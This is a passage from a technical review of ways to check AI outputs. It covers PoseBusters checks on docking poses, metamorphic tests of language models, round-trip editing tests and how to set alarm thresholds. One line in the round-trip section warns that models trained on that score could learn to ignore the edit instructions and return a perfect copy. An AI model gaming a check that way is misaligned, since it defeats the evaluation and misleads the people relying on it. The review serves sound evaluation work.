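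Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model, scored 100% on unit errors and 97% on scale errors, while a much smaller model that Zhang trained for the task scored 92% and 90%. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because it had also settled the disputed labels. The smaller model at first accepted only 36.5% of the converted quantities, but adding such conversions to its training data raised this to 98.2%. For free text, a small learned model may therefore be a better choice than rules, though the model itself also has to be tested.

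Another solution is to avoid free text. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a verifier for scientific reasoning in which the model writes each step as structured data, with an operation, its inputs, a value and a unit. The verifier repeats the operation and compares the value and unit, treating joules and kg·m²/s² as the same. It doesn't have to infer which number belongs to which quantity. It would also catch a model that calculates ½ × 2 × 3² as 18 instead of 9, but not one that chooses a formula that omits the ½.

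*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that tests the equations in a model's mathematical reasoning as the model writes them. The program found a violation in 22–72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The paper suggests dimensional checks as an extension, so these figures cover equations without units.

### Predicted drug poses

Some models predict how a drug molecule, called the ligand, fits into a protein. The ligand's predicted shape and position are called a pose. The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of its atoms, and a pose typically counts as accurate if this is below 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres). But a pose can meet this limit and still contain stretched bonds or atoms that overlap with the protein.

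Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, published a free program that tests for such faults. These are some of its checks:

| Check | A pose passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Bond lengths and angles | Each is at least 75% of its lower reference limit and at most 125% of its upper one |
| Flat rings | All atoms in an aromatic ring lie within 0.25 ångströms of a shared plane |
| Distance to the protein | Each pair of atoms is further apart than 75% of the sum of their radii |
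| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps |
| Strain | The ligand's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 generated shapes |
| Chirality | The ligand is not a mirror image of the intended molecule at any specified centre |

The limits are loose because real structures can look odd. Earlier researchers had proposed a limit of 7 for the energy ratio, which would reject about 5% of the real ligands in a large database. Buttenschoen and colleagues accepted lower recall to avoid false alarms and used a limit of 100, which rejects only one real structure in each of their two test sets.

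In 2023, these checks changed the ranking of the available methods. The table shows results for 85 well-known complexes. Gold and AutoDock Vina are conventional docking programs, and the others are learned models.

| Method | Accurate poses | Accurate poses that pass every check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
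| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first on distance alone but third after the checks. The checks rejected nine in ten of TankBind's accurate poses, often because the chirality or a similar property was wrong.

Newer models lose far fewer accurate poses to the validity checks. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Genesis Molecular AI, reports that 85.9% of best-of-five poses on the Runs N' Poses benchmark were accurate and 85.2% were both accurate and valid. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) reports that 89–92% of predictions passed all the checks, depending on the method. Some of the failures were false alarms, in which the program flagged an accurate pose because the ligand sat close to an ion it really binds.

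A high pass rate can be misleading if it includes tests that a bad pose would also pass. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) describes a run with 22 PoseBusters tests. Two only confirm that the files load. Another six compare the ligand with water and other small molecules near the protein, and they always passed because the input files contained none. Only the other 14 tests could find a fault in a pose.

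### Valid poses in the wrong place

Passing the checks is weak evidence that a pose is correct. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that each predicted 25 poses per complex. None of the 25 poses passed PoseBusters in 6.2% of all cases, and the rate was similar, at 5.5%, in cases where all 25 were structurally correct.

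These figures also limit the alarm's possible recall. When Broster and colleagues took the pose with the highest confidence score for each complex, about 60% were correct and 40% were wrong. Even if every complex without a valid pose had been among the wrong ones, the alarm would have caught only 6.2 of every 40 wrong predictions, or about 16%. The true figure must be lower because some of those predictions were correct. By the same arithmetic, at least a third of the remaining predictions were probably wrong.

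Comparing the 25 poses with each other worked much better. Broster and colleagues measured how far each pose was from its three nearest neighbours and combined the distances into one score. This score had an AUC of 87% for predicting whether the chosen pose was correct, compared with 76% for the models' own confidence. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 96% of the chosen poses were correct, compared with 6% in the tenth with the least. The score needs repeated runs, and a model can still produce the same wrong pose 25 times.

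More detailed physics doesn't necessarily help. *Pyrite* (2026) tested MM-GBSA, a standard estimate of binding energy, on poses from three public models, and it barely beat chance at choosing the best pose. Among the 25 poses from a company's model with the best MM-GBSA scores for each complex, a better score could go with a worse pose.

Developers can also build the checks into the search for new molecules. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), the generator's objective can include the share of PoseBusters tests that a molecule passes. This should produce fewer impossible molecules, but a pass is then weaker evidence that a molecule is good, because the search favors molecules that pass.

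Repairing a pose before checking it can also hide a failure. Buttenschoen and colleagues ran a physics program that shifts the ligand's atoms to lower its energy, and many more of the learned models' poses then passed. The program can flatten a bent ring and shorten a stretched bond, but if the ligand is in the wrong pocket, the repair may only remove the errors that would have flagged the pose. A monitor should therefore record whether a pose passed before the repair.

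### Filtering invalid molecules

Chemical language models write molecules as strings of text, usually in SMILES notation. Ethanol is CCO, and benzene is c1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that close the ring. If the model leaves out the second 1, the ring never closes and the string is invalid. A string can also give a carbon atom five bonds. Standard chemistry software finds both errors.

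Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, argues that it is a mistake to prevent models from generating invalid strings. Many researchers saw these strings as a weakness and tried to prevent them, for example with SELFIES, a notation in which every string represents a valid molecule. According to *Ludwig Link*, a newsletter from Skinnider's institute, Ludwig Cancer Research, invalid strings tend to be outputs to which the model gave a low probability, so discarding them removes some of its worst outputs and leaves a better set of molecules. Forcing every output to be valid made the models learn less well and explore fewer kinds of molecule.

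The validity check is useful here because mistakes in chemistry and mistakes in notation tend to occur together. If a model can't write an invalid string, even its poor guesses are valid molecules, so the check can't flag them. The reaction model that can't lose atoms has the same drawback, since its output always passes a balance check.

Tao, Tang and colleagues also found in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* that general language models did worse with SELFIES than with SMILES. The models had limited success at correcting invalid strings, so it may be safer to discard an invalid string and generate another than to ask the model to repair it.

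A string can pass these checks and still represent the wrong molecule. If a user asks for ethanol and the model writes CCN, the string is valid but represents ethylamine. Catching that error requires a rule from the request, such as "contains oxygen", or a database. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) took the second approach and compared molecular formulas with outside reference values, so its program isn't an invariant check. Even with reference values, only 51% of the program's alarms were correct, though it caught 92% of the wrong formulas. A language-model judge without tools caught 71%, and 86% of its alarms were correct.

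### Conservation laws in generated video

PoseBusters can be a short geometry program because a pose is a list of atoms and coordinates. A program that tests laws of motion in a video must first work out from the pixels where the objects are.

Suppose a generated video shows a white pool ball rolling at 2 m/s into a stationary ball of the same mass. The white ball should stop and the other should move off at about 2 m/s. If the white ball stops but the other moves off at only 1.5 m/s, a quarter of the momentum is missing. If both balls roll on together at 1 m/s, momentum is conserved but half of the kinetic energy is gone. That would be right for two lumps of clay but not for pool balls, and a check that only requires energy not to increase would miss the error.

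*PVBench* (2026) measures momentum by dividing the difference between the expected and observed momentum by the total. The ratio of the masses comes from the prompt, since a video doesn't show how heavy a ball is. The positions come from SpatialTracker V2, a learned model that follows objects from frame to frame. For magnets and static electricity, *PVBench* uses a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge the video. The division takes little compute, but the check as a whole takes much more, and a tracking error looks the same as a violation of physics.

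Small tracking errors matter because acceleration is calculated from differences between successive changes in position. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the heights of a falling ball in three successive frames. The magnitude of y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ should always be gΔt², where g is 9.8 m/s² and Δt is the time between frames. At 24 frames per second, this is 1.7 cm, or about 9 pixels if the picture is 1,080 pixels high and shows two metres. If the tracking error is typically one pixel per frame and independent between frames, the error in the result is √(1² + 2² + 1²), or 2.4 pixels, about 27% of the expected value. Averaging over more frames reduces this error, but a fall of one metre lasts only about 11 frames.

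Bouncing balls allow a simpler test. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) compares real and generated videos. In the real videos, the ball's total energy stays nearly constant between bounces and falls at each bounce. The study excludes generated clips in which the object vanishes, splits into two or never moves. Excluding them makes sense when measuring energy, but a runtime monitor should raise an alarm when the ball vanishes or splits.

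Other laws are harder to check. One prompt in *T2VPhysBench* (2025) asks for water poured from one cup into another with the total amount unchanged. To check this, a program would have to estimate the volume of moving water from a flat picture. *Principia* (2026) avoids some exact measurements. For projectiles and momentum, it tests only whether distances come in the right order. This should tolerate more tracking error, but it also accepts a ball that travels twice as far as it should if the order is still right.

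*Principia* tested six video generators, and *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight on 40 tasks. Both found that videos can look good or move smoothly and still fail physical tests. A simple check for flicker or sudden jumps would therefore miss many of these failures. Both studies used controlled conditions, usually with one simple event per clip, so they don't show how many false alarms the same tests would raise on ordinary videos, where the camera moves, objects pass behind each other and the user may have asked for slow motion or a cartoon.

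## Metamorphic tests that compare answers to related inputs

A metamorphic test runs a system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. It can catch errors that checks of length and format miss. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Chile, the name of the wrong city can still have a suitable length and format. But a program can ask the model again in different words, and if the two answers name different cities, at least one must be wrong.

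### Testing without known answers

In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling correct results from incorrect ones. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues describe the oracle problem as having no oracle, or only one that takes too many resources to use.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking a program by comparing its answers to related inputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns different distances, the tester can tell it has a fault without knowing the true distance.

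Chen and colleagues were especially interested in tests that a program had passed, because a faulty program can still return a correct result. They describe a search program that skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of a list. It still returns the correct position, six, when it looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program finds neither.

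*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, 2016) gives an even simpler example from trigonometry. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can compare a sine function's results for x and π − x without knowing the correct value of either. As with other invariants, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a program that returns zero for every angle also passes.

### Four kinds of relation

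Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

A metamorphic test runs the model f on at least two inputs. If the inputs have the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must have the relation Rₒ, and the model violates the metamorphic relation if they don't. In a paraphrase test, Rᵢ means that the follow-up input x₂ is a paraphrase of the source input x₁, and Rₒ means that the answers f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the same.

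| Expected effect | Source input | Follow-up input | What the outputs must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change under paraphrase | "Which river flows through Vienna?" | "What is the name of Vienna's river?" | Same river |
| Reversal under negation | "Is 91 a prime number?" | "Is 91 not a prime number?" | Opposite truth values |
| Shift by a known amount | A list of payments to add up | The same list with €10 added | Second total is €10 higher |
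| Restoration by a round trip | A ledger to split by category | The resulting files, to merge again | Original ledger returns |

All four tests can miss errors. If a model treats 91 as prime in both questions, its answers are consistent but wrong, since 91 is 7 × 13. If it leaves out the same payment both times, the totals still differ by €10, but a simple program that adds up the payments would catch the mistake.

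The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, a method for testing models that turn questions into database queries. It varies the question and checks whether the query results are equal or one contains the other. For example, the customers in France who placed an order this year must be a subset of all customers in France. A program can run both queries and compare the rows exactly, without using a language model for the comparison.

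### From offline test to runtime monitor

An offline test uses source and follow-up inputs prepared in advance and counts how often the model violates the relation. A runtime monitor uses the user's request as the source input. It generates variants of the request, runs the model on each, compares the answers and raises an alarm if they violate the relation.

Testing a request with five paraphrases takes six model runs instead of one, plus any runs needed to write the paraphrases or judge the answers. The monitor can run the paraphrases in parallel with the original request, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the compute. If it varies the model's answer instead, it has to wait for that answer.

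Chen and colleagues intended their method for live systems as well as testing, and they set two conditions. First, constructing a follow-up test and checking its result should each take less time than running the program. A script that swaps words easily meets this condition, but a monitor that uses a large language model to write each variant may not. Second, follow-up tests must not change live data. If a model can place orders, it might place a second one in response to a paraphrased request, so the monitor has to run that request in a copy of the system or without permission to act.

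An offline tester also benefits from any violation that reveals a fault, whichever answer is wrong. A runtime monitor has to judge the answer the user will receive, so it raises a false alarm when that answer is right and only the answer to the paraphrase is wrong. A test that is good at finding faults in a model can therefore be bad at detecting wrong answers in use.

### How often language models violate the relations

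Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They then tested 36 of the relations on four tasks with GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. In 561,267 test groups, each with a source input and its follow-ups, the violation rate averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

These aren't error rates, because a test can fail even when the input doesn't change. One of the 36 relations sends the same input twice and checks that the answers match. It failed 10% of the time, while the paraphrase test failed 17% of the time. More than half of the paraphrase violations may therefore have come from randomness in the model or mistakes in the comparison rather than from the new wording.

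The datasets included correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the answer to each source input was right. Of all tests, 10% had a wrong source answer and a violation, 27% had a wrong source answer and no violation, 11% had a correct source answer and a violation, and 53% had a correct source answer and no violation. Used as a monitor, the tests would have flagged about 27% of wrong answers and 17% of correct ones.

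That looks like a weak but useful signal, but it nearly disappears within each task. These percentages are calculated from the rounded results for each one:

| Task | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about a text | 13% | 12% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 21% | 18% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 28% | 27% |
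| Naming the relation between two people or things | 34% | 31% |

The overall gap arises largely because the last task had by far the most wrong answers and the most violations. Within a task, an alarm was almost no help in predicting whether the source answer was right. Some individual relations may predict this better, since the table averages over many. The reference answers for the last task are also incomplete, because two things can be related in several ways and the test accepted only one.

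The metamorphic relation with the 80% violation rate works better for testing than for monitoring. It swaps two names in a directional relationship, such as parent and child, and the model should then name the opposite relationship. Cho and colleagues recommend it to developers because it often exposes real faults. As a monitor, however, it would have flagged about 94% of wrong source answers and 93% of correct ones.

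### Three causes of false alarms

Cho and colleagues inspected 967 violations by hand and found that 62% revealed a real fault. The rest were false alarms even for a tester who only wanted to know whether either answer was wrong. These false alarms had three main causes, each of which needs a different remedy.

The most common was a bad variant, meaning a follow-up input that changed too much or too little. For example, a program that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. This made the question unreadable, so a different answer to it wouldn't show that the original answer was wrong.

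Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, multiply a test's violation rate by the similarity between the original and changed texts to reduce the influence of bad variants. In their example, a test with a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a more destructive test with a violation rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. The score helps engineers choose tests, but a monitor still has to reject individual bad variants.

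Sometimes the variant is fine but the relation doesn't hold for the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings shouldn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may legitimately make its sentiment score more positive. The reviewers put only one violation in this category, though the line between this category and bad variants isn't sharp.

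The third cause is a faulty comparison. Cho and colleagues used a small learned model to decide whether free-text answers had the same meaning. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because this model treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. In the task of naming relations, 24% occurred because several answers were right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I. Tasks with a fixed set of labels had few or no such problems, so having the generative model choose from a list helps where the task allows it.

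Repeating a failed test doesn't necessarily remove false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violations nine more times, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the violations they had inspected, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad variants, since rerunning a test doesn't fix its variant. A monitor that reported only repeatable violations would keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real faults. Repetition works better against false alarms caused by faulty comparisons, at most 11% of which failed every time.

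*From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, argues that the ambiguity of language makes false alarms hard to avoid. Even a real violation may not lead to a repair, because the cause of a language model's error may be spread over billions of parameters. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads to code that a programmer can fix.

Newer studies check the variants and comparisons more directly. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines whether verifying the meaning of each variant makes the tests more valid. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It changes the documents before or after the system splits them into passages, and a language model judges whether the answers are equivalent. People then check a sample to determine whether the change preserved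 the meaning and whether the judge was right.

### Varying the answer instead of the question

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, describe MetaQA, a method that works on the model's answer:

1. The model gives a short answer to the question.
2. It writes several statements that mean the same and several that contradict the answer.
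3. In separate calls, it judges whether each statement is true.
4. A program gives 1 point for each inconsistent verdict and 0.5 for each "not sure", then divides by the number of statements. It raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

For a correct answer, the model should accept every restatement and reject every contradiction. Yang and colleagues compare this method with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier one that checks whether repeated answers agree.

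In one example, a model repeats the common myth that people use about 10% of their brains. It mostly gives the same answer when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT assigns a suspicion score of only 0.2. But when the model judges restatements of the claim, it rejects them as false, and the MetaQA score is 0.75. Rephrasing a question can therefore expose an error that repeating it misses. One variant in this example is faulty, because the model wrote "90% of their brains are typically unused" as a contradiction of the 10% claim when it actually restates it.

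The test used 1,582 questions from three datasets and counted factually incorrect answers as hallucinations. With GPT-4o, MetaQA caught 50% of the hallucinations at a precision of 70%, while SelfCheckGPT caught 31% at a precision of 63%. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, Yang and colleagues report average F1 scores of 43.5% for MetaQA and 20.5% for SelfCheckGPT. But their scores for the individual datasets average 42.7% and 22.9%, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

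MetaQA's F1 scores should also be compared with the score from flagging every answer. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, 51% of Mistral-7B's answers were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would give an F1 score of 68%. MetaQA scored only 50%. It did better with GPT-4o, which hallucinated 28% of the time on the same dataset. MetaQA scored 66%, compared with 44% for flagging every answer.

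MetaQA doesn't need a second model, but with GPT-3.5 it raised the average number of tokens per question from 101 to 1,604. That is about 16 times as many, compared with about 18 times for SelfCheckGPT.

*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adapts the idea to systems that answer from retrieved documents. It uses a language model to split the answer into claims and write variants of each. Another call checks every variant against the documents. The answer gets the score of its worst claim, so one invented detail can raise an alarm in a long, otherwise correct answer.

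The results look much better than MetaQA's. Sok and colleagues tested 67 answers about a company's internal documents, 31 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. The four configurations they selected for repeated tests had average F1 scores of 91–94%. But the sample is small, and they chose these configurations from 26 candidates using the same answers. They also didn't test a judge that compares only the original claims with the documents, so it's unclear how much the metamorphic variants help.

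Each claim tested also adds a small chance of a false alarm, just as each additional check does, so a long answer is more likely than a short one to be flagged wrongly.

Another method, Drowzee, is an offline test with known answers. It takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives others using logical rules. In the original version, *Drowzee* (2024), the correct answer is "yes" to questions that agree with the derived facts and "no" to questions that contradict them. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) added questions about time. One was whether the television series *Ben 10* aired in the first three years after 2000. Claude 3.5 correctly stated that it ran from 2005 to 2008 but still answered yes.

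Li and colleagues report hallucination rates across nine models of 24.7–59.8% on ordinary questions and 16.7–39.2% on questions about time. These rates measure how often the models failed the test questions, not what share of hallucinations Drowzee would catch in use. Drowzee could check a live answer only if its database contained the relevant facts.

The methods differ in how much they rely on language models apart from producing the original answer:

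| Method | What writes the variants | What judges the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | Conventional programs for 15 relations, Hermes 2 for the others | Direct comparison or a small similarity model |
| MetaQA | The model under test | The model under test |
| MetaRAG | GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini | One or more GPT-4.1 models, in some configurations with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Drowzee | Logical rules and question templates | A comparison of the response's meaning and structure with the known answer |

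### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Round trips suit long documents, where a user may miss one changed figure among hundreds. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model edits a document, then receives the result in a new session with an instruction to reverse the edit. In one task, it splits a ledger into a file for each expense category and then merges the files in date order, which should restore the original ledger.

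A program parses the original and restored documents and scores how similar they are. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each contribute 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each field because general methods missed important differences. General similarity scores, including those from GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

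Each run consisted of ten round trips, or 20 edits. A large failure in the table is a drop of at least ten percentage points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 2 edits | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
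| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

The three best models in the study lost about 25% of the content on average. Newer models may do better, since scores rose quickly between model generations. Results also varied by field. Most models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a final score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Large failures in a few round trips caused more than 80% of the total loss for each of the three models, while many other round trips restored the document almost perfectly. Even a loose limit on the similarity score would therefore let a monitor catch most of the damage that a round trip can reveal.

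Weaker models mainly deleted content, which changes the number of ledger entries or ingredients. The best models mainly kept the items but altered their contents, which a count would miss. As models improve, a monitor may therefore need to compare the contents of each item as well as the number of items.

A failed round trip doesn't show whether the edit or its reversal went wrong. The user receives only the edited document, so an error in the reversal alone causes a false alarm. If the two steps are equally likely to fail and rarely fail together, about half of the alarms will be false.

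A round trip can also hide an error. If a model converts dollars to euros at the wrong rate and then converts them back at the same rate, it gets the original amounts back. In translation, "He went to the bank" can become "Er ging zum Ufer" ("He went to the riverbank") and then "He went to the bank" again.

The easiest way for a model to pass is to ignore both instructions and return a perfect copy. Laban and colleagues warn that models could learn to do this if developers trained them on the score. A monitor should therefore also check the edited document. For the ledger, it could confirm that there is one file per category and that the amounts in the files add up to the original total.

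Ordinary software can also produce a successful undo. *ECHO* (2026) describes a presentation editor that restored all 11 test files exactly, in one case after 445 operations. Its undo function uses saved snapshots of the file, so the result shows that users can recover from a bad edit, but not that the model's edits were right.

### Errors that survive every variant

All of these tests depend on wrong answers being less stable than correct ones. Suppose a monitor uses five independent variants and raises an alarm if any violates the relation. If a correct answer passes each variant with probability 0.98, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Recall depends on how often a wrong answer passes.

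| Chance that a wrong answer survives one variant | Recall with five variants | Precision if 10% of answers are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 67% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 21% |
| 0.98 | 9.6% | 10% |

In the last row, wrong answers are as stable as correct ones, so an alarm doesn't help identify wrong answers. Flagged answers are wrong 10% of the time, the same rate as all answers. The monitor still uses five extra model runs per request.

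Real variants are rarely independent, so the first row can overstate recall. Suppose half of the wrong answers are stable and pass each variant with probability 0.98, while the other half pass with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.80, but five variants catch only 9.6% of the stable errors and 91% of the unstable ones, so overall recall is 50% instead of 67%.

Adding more variants doesn't help the monitor distinguish stable errors from correct answers. With 20 variants, it catches nearly all unstable errors, but it flags 33% of stable errors and 33% of correct answers.

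In Cho and colleagues' results by task, alarms carry almost no information. Cho and colleagues point out that a wrong answer to the source input often leads to a similar wrong answer to the follow-up. This is especially a problem when people can't check the answers themselves, because they can mistake agreement for confirmation.

An error's stability depends on the test as well as the model. The model repeated the myth about the brain when asked the question again, but did not endorse it when asked to judge the claim. Before deployment, an engineer can measure how often wrong and correct answers pass by running the variants on a few hundred answers that people have already graded. If wrong answers pass about as often as correct ones, a different metamorphic relation may help, but more variants of the same kind won't.

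## Setting thresholds and acting on alarms

An engineer who deploys a check must decide how sensitive to make it and what to do after an alarm. Both decisions depend on how often the model is wrong. A check that does well on a test set full of errors can raise almost nothing but false alarms in a service where errors are rare.

### Running the check silently first

A careful introduction has six steps:

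1. Run the check on live outputs without acting on its alarms.
2. Draw one random sample of outputs that raised an alarm and another of outputs that didn't, and have people label both.
3. Estimate recall and the false-alarm rate, weighting each sample by the number of outputs it represents.
4. Choose the threshold from the costs of a miss and a false alarm.
5. Choose a response to alarms and switch it on.
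6. Repeat the trial whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of input changes.

The silent run can reveal problems that a test set misses. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested monitors on a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled requests correctly, and a program planted faults in copies of its runs. One rule, which required the agent to use its tools in a fixed order, caught all 50 of the faults it targeted and raised no false alarms on the correct runs. But when a language model replaced the script, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed all the other rules. Some of these may have been real faults, but a rule that flags over half of such runs needs investigation before it can block anything.

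The people who label outputs shouldn't see whether the check raised an alarm. Amit Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, wrote a program that sorts badly formatted outputs into categories, then labelled samples by hand. Verma agreed with the program on 97% of outputs when its answer was visible and on 69% when it was hidden. In 18 of the 31 disagreements with the answer hidden, Verma couldn't confirm by eye that a text exceeded its length limit. It makes sense to ask people whether an output is wrong for its purpose and to use the program for counting length.

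Repeating the trial matters because a new model can make different mistakes. In Amit Verma's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrapped its answer in code-block markers in 502 attempts, but this mistake made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures. If the monitor uses a learned model, even a software update can change its behaviour. When Mohammadi updated the serving software for a language-model judge and kept the prompt the same, the judge's false alarms on the same 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23.

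### Why recall requires unflagged outputs

Suppose the silent run covers 10,000 outputs and the check flags 555. People label 200 of the alarms and find 22 wrong outputs. Precision is about 11%, so the 555 alarms should contain about 61 wrong outputs. But we can't estimate recall from these labels, because nobody has labeled the other 9,445 outputs. Recall is 100% if those are all correct, but only about 11% if 500 of them are wrong.

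Now suppose people also label 400 unflagged outputs and find two errors. That suggests about 47 errors among all the unflagged outputs and a recall of 56%. With only two errors, though, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, so recall could be from about 26% to 91%.

Measuring recall accurately can take thousands of labels when errors are rare. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common, can reduce the number of labels needed if the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. Planting errors gives a quicker estimate, but only for the kinds of error planted.

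A recall figure also needs a false-alarm rate measured on the same kind of input. One of Mohammadi's judges read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of planted fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty and correct runs. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

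### Precision when errors are rare

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Of all outputs, a share r × b is wrong and flagged, while a share f × (1 − b) is correct and flagged. This gives:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to 100,000 outputs and a check with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
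| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12,000 | 4,000 | 75% |
| 1% | 600 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would read 83 correct flagged outputs for every wrong one and might soon stop paying attention. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700 correct outputs.

Benchmarks often contain far more errors than normal use, since their makers need enough errors to study. Of Mohammadi's 400 runs, 300 were faulty. The judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones, so its precision was 85%. Mohammadi calculates that precision would fall to 9% if 5% of runs were faulty. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on HALAS, their deliberately difficult speech dataset, had a precision of 54%. Its false-alarm rate was about 9%,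 so its precision would be about 6% if 1% of transcripts contained a hallucination.

These conversions assume that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, which they may not. Ordinary recordings are easier than those in HALAS and would probably cause fewer false alarms. The formula shows why a benchmark's precision can't be applied to normal use, but measuring the actual precision requires a trial on live outputs.

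### Choosing the threshold from costs

Lowering the maximum speaking rate allowed in a transcript catches more errors but also flags more correct transcripts of fast talkers. The best limit depends on the costs of a missed error and a false alarm. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, reviewing an alarm costs €2, and the reviewer always recognises an error.

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Total cost if a miss costs €20 | Total cost if a miss costs €100 |
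| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0% | 0% | 0 | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| Loose | 40% | 1% | 139 | €1,478 | €6,278 |
| Medium | 60% | 5% | 555 | €1,910 | €5,110 |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 1,070 | €2,540 | €4,140 |

If a miss costs €20, the loose setting is cheapest, and the strict one costs more than having no check at all. If a miss costs €100, the strict setting is cheapest.

Calculating the cost of each additional error caught helps in choosing a threshold. Moving from loose to medium catches 20 more errors but adds 416 alarms, at a cost of about €42 per additional error. Moving from medium to strict costs about €52 per additional error. The medium setting is therefore the best choice only if a miss costs between €42 and €52.

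Different thresholds can be tested on stored outputs. In Amit Verma's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a length limit in 18 of 178 attempts, usually by a small margin. When Verma reran the checks on the stored outputs with higher length limits, all 18 passed the length check, and the overall failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Whether the original limits were too strict depends on how much text the next program can accept.

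Some services instead limit the share of wrong outputs among those that users receive. Blocking every output that is flagged by a check with 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would lower that share from 1% to 0.42%, so this check alone couldn't meet a limit of 0.1%.

Mohandas proposes testing each input against such a maximum. The system generates several outputs for the same input, counts how many break a rule, and declines to answer unless a confidence bound shows that violations are rare enough. With Mohandas's bound, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of outputs break a rule requires generating more than 1,200 outputs for each input, even if none of them breaks one.

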